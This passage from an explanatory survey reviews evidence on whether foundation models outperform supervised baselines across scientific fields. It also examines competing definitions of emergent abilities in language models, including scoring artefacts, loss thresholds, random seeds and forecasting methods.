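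Gains also vary between models. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026) compared pretraining with training from scratch on recordings of electrical activity in muscles, and pretraining improved accuracy in 106 of 171 comparisons. Two versions of Chronos-2 gained about 16 percentage points on average, while several other designs did worse with pretraining than without it. Because the gain depends on the model, the task and the method of adaptation, a developer cannot use results from another model labelled a foundation model as proof that their own benefits from pretraining.

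### Fifty tasks in three sciences

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison with supervised baselines in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*. They chose genomics, satellite imaging and time series because each field had several large pretrained models and a standard set of tests. Many of the papers presenting these models had compared them only with other foundation models.

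A fair supervised baseline needs a design that suits the task, and designing one by hand for more than fifty tasks would take too long. Xu and colleagues automated the work. For genomics and satellite images, their system, DASHA, has four steps:

1. Start with standard convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a sequence or across an image.
2. For each layer, search for the filter width and the spacing between the points it covers that best suit the task.
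3. Search for good training settings.
4. Choose the best version on validation data and train it on the task's labelled examples.

For time series they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old, which predicts the next value from the previous p values:

xₜ = c + a₁xₜ₋₁ + a₂xₜ₋₂ + … + aₚxₜ₋ₚ

Their version, Auto-AR, first tests whether to model the values or the changes between them. It chooses p with a formula that rewards a close fit but penalises extra terms, and then fits the coefficients. The largest resulting model has 513 parameters.

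| Field | Tasks | Plainer supervised model | Tuned supervised model | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (average score) | 18 | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite images (average score) | 9 | 73.97 | 77.85 | 78.80 |
| Time series (average error, lower is better) | 28 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.538 |

In genomics, whether pretraining appears to help depends on the baseline. Caduceus, the pretrained model with the highest average score, beats an ordinary convolutional network by 0.031 but loses to the tuned one by 0.036. In time series, the weak baseline in the table is Auto-ARIMA, an automated method that usually uses only about the last five time steps. Xu and colleagues used a baseline that could draw on as many as 512, which removed most of the pretrained models' apparent advantage.

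DASHA's lead in genomics is less general than the averages suggest, because it comes largely from tasks on histone modification (chemical changes to the proteins that DNA winds around). When Xu and colleagues ranked the models on each task, DASHA's average rank was 3.69, barely ahead of a version of the Nucleotide Transformer at 3.81. In satellite imaging, larger pretrained models consistently did better than smaller ones, which suggests that they made some use of their pretraining data.

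A common argument for pretraining is that it helps when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues tested this by using only 20% of the training data for each task. One pretrained model beat the supervised baseline in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics. The baselines remained competitive, but in genomics the pretrained models did better against the baseline than they had with the full data.

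These experiments do not isolate the effect of the pretrained weights, because DASHA could choose a new network design for every task while each foundation model kept the same one. Pretraining might have improved DASHA's networks too. Xu and colleagues also did their own fine-tuning of the satellite models and got systematically lower scores on earlier benchmarks than the models' developers had reported, which may have made the baseline look better by comparison. They tested only classification and forecasting, although biologists also use genomic models to explore data.

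Even so, if a lightly modified standard network can match the best pretrained models in a field, that field has not had what Xu and colleagues call a "BERT moment", the point when pretrained models clearly beat supervised ones.

One proposed explanation for genomics is that DNA is poorly suited to this kind of training. According to *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026), the surrounding letters reveal little about a hidden letter of DNA, so models trained to guess it make uncertain predictions that differ from model to model, and they make little use of the relationships between letters. A sentence usually gives much stronger clues to a missing word.

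### Forecasts for one house and for 200 power lines

A smaller study, *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion from much weaker evidence. It used two years of daily electricity consumption from a single home to compare a fine-tuned version of TimesFM, a pretrained model with over 500 million parameters, with SAMFormer, which has 49,500 parameters and was trained from scratch. SAMFormer's average error was 4.28 and TimesFM's was 4.49.

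The difference is about 5% and comes from one household. Each forecast used 128 days to predict the next 128, and two years contain fewer than three non-overlapping 256-day periods. The same paper lists an error of 3.78 for TiReX, another pretrained model, with the same settings and no fine-tuning. If both tests covered the same days, a foundation model beat SAMFormer without training on the household's data. The result is therefore stronger evidence about TimesFM than about pretrained models in general.

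Karaouli and colleagues also tested the pretrained models on artificial waves. TimesFM's error was 0.13 on one set of regular waves and 1.13 on one set of irregular ones. The researchers link such drops in accuracy to the distance between the test data and the pretraining data, but the irregular waves were also harder to predict, because the models' input covered only part of each cycle. Separating the two explanations would require testing a supervised model on the same waves.

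*Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear success for pretrained models, with far more data. The researchers forecast the load on 200 local power lines, each serving about 36 homes on average, for four days at a time. Their conventional models were trained on a year of data from 160 of the lines. The pretrained models were not trained on any of the lines and received only the previous two weeks of measurements, plus calendar and weather information.

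Chronos-2 had a typical error of 3.84 kilowatts, compared with 4.18 for the best conventional model, a set of decision trees called XGBoost+. TabPFN-TS, a forecasting version of TabPFN, had an error of 4.14, although TabPFN was trained on artificial tables. For zero-shot results like these, the supervised baseline is the only informative comparison, because an untrained copy of the network would have random weights and produce meaningless forecasts.

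Stronger baselines might have narrowed the lead. Two of the trained neural networks had larger errors than a simple average of the same weekday over the previous four weeks, which suggests they were poorly suited to the task or poorly tuned. XGBoost+ received only four days of history because longer inputs took too long to run. The weather information was also better than a grid operator would have four days ahead, and Chronos-2's error rose to 4.81 without it.

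Electricity use and river levels have different causes, so it is unclear why training on one should help a model forecast the other. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Language of Time* that different time series share short patterns, such as a steep rise followed by a sudden drop, much as different texts share words. They cut series from several fields into 38,000 short segments and sorted these into 32 groups of similar shapes. The group sizes closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies follow the same law. This makes a shared vocabulary of shapes plausible, but it does not show that forecasting models succeed by using one.

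### Medical images from unfamiliar sources

Medical scans allow more direct tests of distribution shift, because hospitals differ in their scanners and patients. *nnFoundation* (2026) presents models that outline organs and other structures in three-dimensional scans. The Dice score measures how well a model's outline overlaps with an expert's, with 100 as a perfect match. A network trained from scratch scored 70.4 on unfamiliar kinds of data, which was 87.4% of its score on familiar ones. Pretraining added 4.5 points on the unfamiliar data and raised that percentage by 1.4 points. These figures imply that pretraining also added roughly 4 points on familiar data, so most of the improvement under distribution shift came from a better model overall and only a little from greater resistance to the shift.

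*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes a brain-scan competition that compared 19 pretrained models with two supervised baselines. The pretrained models were fine-tuned on data from a different source than the test scans. The first baseline was also trained on data from a different source, while the second was trained on data from the same source as the test scans. Sixteen of the pretrained models ranked above the first baseline, but only two ranked above the second. Pretraining usually helped with unfamiliar scans, but it rarely made up for having no labelled scans from the place where doctors would use the model.

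A model that outperformed other foundation models in earlier tests may also fail to beat a simple network. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compared several pretrained models with an ordinary convolutional network on 41 combinations of task and scan type. Existing foundation models did not consistently beat the convolutional network, but the paper's new model did, improving a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy by 3.7% on average.

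### The dispute over single-cell models

Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell, and several groups have pretrained models on such measurements from millions of cells. One proposed use of these models is to predict the effect of a perturbation, in which an experimenter turns a gene's activity up or down. A reliable prediction could spare researchers an expensive experiment.

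Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. For pairs of genes, their main baseline only adds up the two separate effects:

prediction = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y_A and y_B are the activity levels after perturbing gene A or gene B alone, and y₀ is the level in untreated cells. If a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 7 after perturbing A and 6 after perturbing B, the prediction for both together is 8. The neural networks learned from 100 single perturbations and 62 pairs, then predicted another 62 pairs. All the networks had substantially larger errors than the sum, which used no data on pairs.

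Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that, for single genes not perturbed in the training data, none of the networks consistently made better predictions than the average effect of the training perturbations. A linear model did best when it was pretrained on perturbations in another type of cell. Pretraining on large collections of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random numbers. The problem may therefore be the choice of pretraining data, since data from unperturbed cells contain little direct information about the effects of perturbations.

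*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes these negative results largely to the metrics used. *Diversity by Design* (2025) explains how common metrics can mislead. Suppose that every perturbation changes 990 genes in the same way, perhaps because the procedure stresses the cells, and changes ten other genes in a way specific to that perturbation. Predicting the average effect of all perturbations would then be right for 990 genes but miss the specific effects, which are what the biologist wants to know. The paper proposes giving more weight to the informative genes and scaling each score between those of a deliberately poor prediction and a very good one.

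This objection is reasonable, but it does not show that pretraining makes the foundation models better on the new metrics. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is still open and that the metric should depend on the intended use. Later results are mixed. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that no model was best across all datasets and metrics, and that models good at grouping ordinary cells were not necessarily good at predicting perturbations. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (November 2026) described a linear method, COMPASS, that outperformed scGPT and other neural networks on cell types absent from its training data.

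### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model might transfer to new tasks because it has learned the structure behind its data. A model that predicts planets' positions using the law of gravity, for instance, could also calculate forces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called the inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when a few examples fit many patterns.

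The probe is easiest to follow with the board game Othello:

1. State the structure that the model should have learned, as a rule that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For example, label each board 0 or 1 at random, so that two lists of moves leading to the same board always have the same label.
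3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Give the copies new inputs. If the model relies on the board, each copy should give the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same board. Across the copies, the answers for different boards should often differ.

No single answer is correct for a board whose label the copy has never seen, so the probe measures only whether the model treats identical states alike and different states differently.

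For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted them almost perfectly on new systems. In Newtonian mechanics, a solar system's state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so they created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities. They fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each dataset and compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly. The fine-tuned transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

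They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. In Newton's theory, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched the transformer's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of an oracle.

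Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues represented coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training to stop small errors from growing, and varied how many past positions the model could see. When the model saw two, which are enough to determine the next position in a Newtonian system, they could read the force almost exactly from the network's internal activity. When it saw 100, they could instead read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, a result closer to Kepler's description of orbits.

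The version with the ellipses predicted positions better, because a long history made it less sensitive to noise. In this case, predicting well and learning the underlying force required different designs. Liu and colleagues showed that the network contained information about force, but they did not run the inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues used to test whether a model used such information when learning something new.

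### Whether a foundation model has to learn the underlying structure

The Othello results are a good reason not to require the right structure, because doing so would disqualify a model whose pretraining clearly helped with a new task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge which player had more pieces on the board, and pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. Yet on the probe, the pretrained transformer was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect) and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84).

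Vafa and colleagues suggest how this can happen. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often had some pieces wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Next-move prediction rewards learning which moves are legal, which often requires only partial knowledge of the board. That knowledge can also help with other tasks, such as counting pieces approximately.

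The probe still helps explain transfer. Among the models that Vafa and colleagues tested, those with better probe results tended to perform better on three new Othello tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. Structure may matter most under distribution shift. For example, a method that only fits ellipses cannot handle a system with two suns of similar size, where planets may not follow ellipses but Newton's law still applies. Liu and colleagues speculate that models which learn the law would cope better with such unfamiliar cases.

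Requiring structure would also be impractical for most foundation models, because the tester has to specify the right structure in advance. Physicists can do that for orbits, but nobody has a complete list of the states behind ordinary text. For a narrow subject, a tester can still check particular quantities. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) did this for Newtonian physics with 56 models that process images and text. The models struggled, despite reasonable results on common-sense questions. These results are a good reason not to build a physics simulator on those models, but do not disqualify them as foundation models.

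### Test data in the training set

All these tests assume that the model has not already seen the answers. If test questions were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out. Suppose a share c of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right, while its true success rate on new questions is s. Its measured score is then

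score = c + (1 − c)s

Suppose a model's true success rate (s) is 60%, and 25% of the test questions (c) leaked into its training data. If it answers every leaked question correctly, it scores 70%, the same as a model with no leaked questions and a true success rate of 70%. Someone who knows c can calculate s from the score, but nobody can know c without searching the training data. Searching is difficult even when the data is public, because a translated or reworded question can give away the answer without matching the original text.

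Contamination also inflates transfer gain. The untrained comparison network has never seen the leaked answers, so any advantage the pretrained model gets from remembering them is counted as a benefit of pretraining. Leaks normally make pretrained models look better, so they cast more doubt on reported successes than on reported failures. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave two of the single-cell models some measured values from the test data, to test them under the best conditions, and these models still failed to beat the simple baselines.

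When researchers know what a model was trained on, they can exclude its results on any test dataset that overlaps with its pretraining data, as Chen and colleagues did for EEG. When the training data is secret, outsiders need test data that the developer could not have trained on. Kaas and colleagues chose power-line data that became public only after the models they examined were released. Karaouli and colleagues used a household's private records but have since published them, so the same test would be less reliable for a later model.

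Testing on new data can rule out memorised answers, but it cannot show whether the task itself was new to the model. A developer might have trained the model on thousands of other power lines or millions of similar exam questions. Success on a fresh test set would then be generalisation to new examples of a familiar task rather than transfer to a new one, and only the developer would know this.

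## Emergence: three meanings and how each is tested

GPT-3 can pick up a task from a few examples in its input, an ability OpenAI's engineers never wrote into it. This is known as in-context learning. Bommasani and colleagues call it emergent, and their account combines three different claims. They define emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They attribute in-context learning to the increase in scale from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They also write that nobody had anticipated it.

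Later authors often mean only one of these claims by "emergence", so the word now has at least three meanings:

- Induced behaviour: training produced it, and no programmer wrote it in.
- Scale-dependent ability: smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.
- Unpredicted behaviour: nobody expected it before seeing it.

A spam filter that learns to distrust the word "lottery" shows induced behaviour, but very small filters learn this too and it surprises nobody.

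### Behaviour that training induces

Bommasani and colleagues trace homogenization through three periods, from logistic regression to GPT-3, and find behaviour induced by training in each. GPT-3's ability to take on a new task, for example, arose from training. On this account, every model that learns from data has some emergent behaviour, so emergence cannot distinguish foundation models from trained spam filters. Foundation models may have more of it, but Bommasani and colleagues give no way to measure how much.

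A stricter version would require that the training data contain nothing that could have taught the behaviour. In *Position*, a critical review of common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) explain why this is hard to prove. Outsiders cannot check the data if the developer keeps it secret. Even with open data, researchers still have no method for working out how much evidence in the training text, and of what kind, contributed to a particular output. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no evidence that any language model had emergent properties in this sense.

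In-context learning illustrates the difficulty. GPT-3 was not deliberately trained to follow prompts during pretraining, but ordinary web pages contain glossaries, quizzes with answers and lists of translated phrases. To predict the next line of such a page, a model has to continue a pattern from a few examples. Rogers and Luccioni cite experiments suggesting that in-context learning arises only in transformers whose training sequences resemble the test sequences. GPT-3 may therefore have learned to learn in context from its pretraining data without anyone intending it.

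### Abilities that only larger models have

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores typically stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above chance, so extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. This definition is much narrower than the one in the Stanford report, though Bommasani and Liang co-wrote both papers.

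Testing for such an ability requires several models that differ only in scale. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) adds that the result applies to the specific combination of model family, task, scoring method and prompt tested, because changing any one of them can make the pattern appear or disappear.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from earlier experiments. The table lists the smallest model in which each ability appeared. LaMDA and PaLM are Google language models.

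| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers better by writing out the steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths problems better by reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
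| Answering MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These results make it hard to describe GPT-3's in-context learning as a single emergent ability. The 13-billion-parameter version could add three-digit numbers after seeing examples in the prompt, but longer numbers required the full-size model. Performance on TriviaQA's trivia questions rose smoothly with model size, so it is not emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition. With one example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context.

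GPT-3's developers wrongly suspected that the last failure occurred because the model reads text in only one direction. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM also reads in one direction, yet it rose above chance at 540 billion parameters. A family of models can therefore fail at every size researchers have tried and still succeed at a larger one.

The thresholds can also fall. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the largest versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 performed near chance, while a PaLM model did better with 62 billion parameters, less than half as many as either. They suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The table records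 the sizes at which particular models had shown an ability by 2022, which are not necessarily the minimum sizes needed for it.

### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these sudden rises came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a tester marks it right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then

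probability that the whole answer is right = pᴸ

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 increases the share of fully correct answers only from about zero to 11%, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, half as large an improvement, increases the share by almost 50 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

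A small test set exaggerates the effect by making a rare ability look absent. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it would most likely score exactly zero on a test with 100 questions.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In a long sum, one mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong. The formula also does not explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single token. All-or-nothing scoring could cause those jumps. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The score on a whole test can jump if many questions pass this point at similar model sizes.

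Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers appeared to jump as model size increased. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved steadily. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

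"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published results from BIG-bench. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring methods, either exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark of 1 or 0. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly, the jump disappeared when the scoring used the probabilities LaMDA gave to the options.

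Finally, they produced "emergent abilities" on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. These networks had a single hidden layer and one narrow task, so a sharp rise is not enough to make something a foundation model.

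Some jumps would probably also appear by chance, because there are so many places to look for them. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scoring methods per task and ten model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put it at about a million).

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported examples of emergent abilities seemed to be products of the analysis, not that language models can have none. Wei and colleagues had already raised part of the problem when they found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, small models were giving higher probability to the right answers while their test scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because emergent abilities also appeared on many classification tasks, in which a model chooses among fixed answers.

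The choice of score also depends on what someone wants to know. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a score, whatever its mathematical form, has to reflect actual mastery of the task. The sum 4,731 + 2,958 is 7,689. If each digit is one token, the answers 7,688 and 1,689 each have one wrong token, but the second is off by 6,000. Partial credit for correct tokens can help a developer forecast progress, but a customer whose bank uses the model to add up payments cares whether the whole answer is right.

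The jump in the last column of the table is real and important for the customer. Rogers and Luccioni object that it is not unique to large language models, because much simpler models show the same pattern under strict scoring.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. It compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. This loss is the average of −log P over the training text, where P is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% (e⁻²·² ≈ 0.11).

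Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they had reached that loss by being larger or by training on more text.

On eight of the datasets, including TriviaQA, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. On MMLU, for instance, models with a loss above that level scored about 25%, the result expected from guessing among four options.

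The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marks on the exam questions with continuous scores. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Another was the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others).

The Brier score, where lower is better, can also improve without a model learning which answers are correct, so a smooth curve does not prove gradual learning. If four options are correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 2 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, for an average of 1.5. If it instead gives every option 25%, its average falls to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer. Du and colleagues observed a similar early improvement, but the models did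 not do better than 0.75 until they reached the loss threshold.

They therefore propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This solves one problem with defining emergence by model size, because a small model that trains for longer can reach the same loss as a large one. That could explain why LLaMA-13B, a later model with less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, beat GPT-3 on MMLU.

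But the new definition is hard to apply across developers. A model's loss depends on how it divides text into tokens and on how predictable its training text is, so a loss of 2.2 on one company's data may not be comparable to a loss of 2.2 on another's. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on the same public text and adjusting for their different vocabularies.

Their evidence is also stronger for a threshold than for a sudden leap. Once the models' loss fell below 2.2, their scores rose gradually. This meets the requirement that an ability be absent in weaker models and present in stronger ones, but without the sharp jump that made the early examples seem surprising.

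### The part played by chance

Networks of the same size can also differ in whether they acquire an ability. A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and, usually, the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied networks trained to add numbers and then tested on longer numbers than those in training. At many network sizes, some networks did well, others did badly, and few fell in between.

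This can produce a jump even if the chance of success rises smoothly. Suppose that networks score either 10% or 90%, and that the share scoring 90% is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. The average score would rise steadily, from 26% to 42%, 58% and 74%. Yet someone who trained one network of each size might get 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%, and report that the ability emerged at the third size. With other seeds, the jump could come earlier or later.

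Most of the examples that Wei and colleagues collected came from very large models, which are too expensive for most researchers to train repeatedly. The addition experiments mean that a single curve is weak evidence about the size at which an ability appears, though they do not prove that luck determined the result in any of Wei and colleagues' examples.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked language models during training and found that abilities appeared abruptly, at different times for different random seeds. Each ability appeared together with at least one recognisable attention pattern, a regular way in which the network draws on earlier tokens. To test whether the patterns mattered, the researchers copied them into a version of the network from earlier in its training and found that this could bring out the ability. Larger models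 learned the patterns sooner and with more of the seeds, which may be why their abilities seem to depend on scale.

That experiment is better evidence of a real internal change than a test score alone, because the researchers altered the suspected cause and saw the ability change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion more indirectly. It found that several measures of a small model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. Because these measures are continuous, strict marking could not have caused the changes. However, both studies concern jumps during training, and an abrupt change in one model's training does not show that smaller models can never make the same change.

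### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Whether an ability was predicted depends on who was predicting and what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues describe GPT-3's in-context learning as unanticipated, but Wei and colleagues note that researchers were already giving models tasks through prompts before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues also trained GPT-3 partly to test whether in-context learning would improve with scale, though they may not have known how well it would work.

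Rogers and Luccioni point out that if any ability that surprises a model's developers counts as emergent, the same ability can be emergent for one person and not for another. For example, ChatGPT can produce plausible-looking chess moves, though many are illegal. This could surprise a developer who had not checked the training data, but not someone who knows how many records of chess games are on the web.

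Better forecasting can also make a previously unpredicted ability predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when a family of models would begin to perform above chance on a task, using only models that had not yet done so. They relied on the observation that fine-tuning a model on the task can raise its performance above chance even when prompting cannot, and that with more fine-tuning examples, weaker models succeed too.

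They described a model's accuracy as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is its accuracy before the ability appears, and A is how quickly accuracy rises afterwards. E is the loss at which the rise begins. If E is 2.0, a model with a loss of 2.1 stays at B, while one with a loss of 1.9 scores B + 0.1A. They then described how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

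E = k × (log D)^α + C

To make a forecast, they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted k, α and C to the results. They then set D to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt, and used the formula to calculate the loss at which prompting alone should start to work.

Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, with saved versions of the open OpenLLaMA models. Their best estimates of the loss at which an ability would appear were within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases, they predicted this from models trained with a quarter of the computing power needed to reach that point.

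The tests covered abilities that larger models already had, so the researchers could check their method against known answers. Predicting across a fourfold increase in computing power is also a short extrapolation, since GPT-3 used more than ten times as much as the 13-billion-parameter model that first added three-digit numbers. Still, the results undermine the idea that such abilities are unpredictable in principle. They also show that a model scoring at chance on a prompted test may be close to having the ability, because a few hundred examples can be enough to bring it out.

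Forecasts are easier when developers choose the test in advance. Rogers and Luccioni mention that OpenAI optimised its methods for predictable scaling, then predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Wei and colleagues instead looked back at tests that nobody had designed for forecasting.

### Limits and levels of description

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a mathematical definition of emergence that doesn't refer to jumps in test scores. It represents a model's performance as ℰ(N, P, K), where N is the amount of training data, P the number of parameters and K the number of training steps. Under this definition, a model displays "emergent intelligence" if ℰ approaches a fixed value as all three grow without bound.

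They treat a network as a stack of blocks, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The model grows by adding blocks. Whether the whole stack settles down depends largely on how much each block stretches the difference between two inputs when someone applies it repeatedly. Their measure of this is

Lip(T) = lim L(Tⁿ)^(1/n), as n grows without bound

where Tⁿ means applying the block n times and L is the largest factor by which the result stretches any difference. A block that doubles its input has Lip(T) = 2. Ten of them multiply every difference by 1,024, so the output runs out of control as the stack grows. A block that halves its input has Lip(T) = 0.5, and a long stack of them squeezes every input towards zero, which leaves nothing to distinguish one input from another.

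Shu and colleagues prove that a stable limit requires every block after some point in the stack to have Lip(T) of at most 1, and requires the blocks to become similar quickly enough. They conclude that emergence occurs only in the borderline case where the blocks approach a block with Lip(T) = 1. By their analysis, GPT-2's design meets the conditions, but GPT-1's does not.

The theory may help engineers choose designs that remain stable as they add layers, but its definition of emergence is far from the usual one. If performance improves smoothly towards a maximum, the limit exists even though no ability appears suddenly. Taken literally, the definition would also count a family of models that performed at chance at every size, because a constant score has a limit. The definition applies to a design as it grows, so it cannot distinguish GPT-2 from a much smaller model with the same kind of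 blocks. BERT's blocks follow the original transformer design, as GPT-1's do, so requiring emergence in this sense might exclude one of the Stanford report's main examples.

Complexity scientists study how large numbers of interacting parts, such as molecules or ants, produce patterns that are easier to describe at a higher level. For example, a physicist can use a gas's pressure, volume and temperature to predict how it will expand, without tracking each molecule. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell apply this idea to language models. They use "emergence" to mean that a system has new higher-level properties, which can be described with far fewer variables instead of through the detailed mechanism.

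To show emergence of this kind, researchers would have to look inside the network and find a small number of quantities that explain its behaviour. A sudden rise in a test score is not evidence of it, because test scores don't measure how the network produces its answers. If a model adds numbers by keeping track of digits and carries, for example, someone should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes, from those quantities without following billions of weights. Such a finding would count as evidence whether the ability had appeared suddenly or gradually.

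Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they associate with solving problems faster and with fewer resources. A model that gains abilities only by becoming much larger and using more resources would be a poor example of emergent intelligence.

Researchers could, in principle, apply this approach to one finished model, but it may not distinguish foundation models from other networks. Rogers and Luccioni consider a related idea from philosophy, using the example of a tornado, which consists of dust and debris but behaves in ways that its parts do not. They accept that language models may be emergent in this sense, since nobody can yet tell from the weights what the models encode, but add that the same is true of most deep networks, including a simple one that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

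### Whether one model can be emergent

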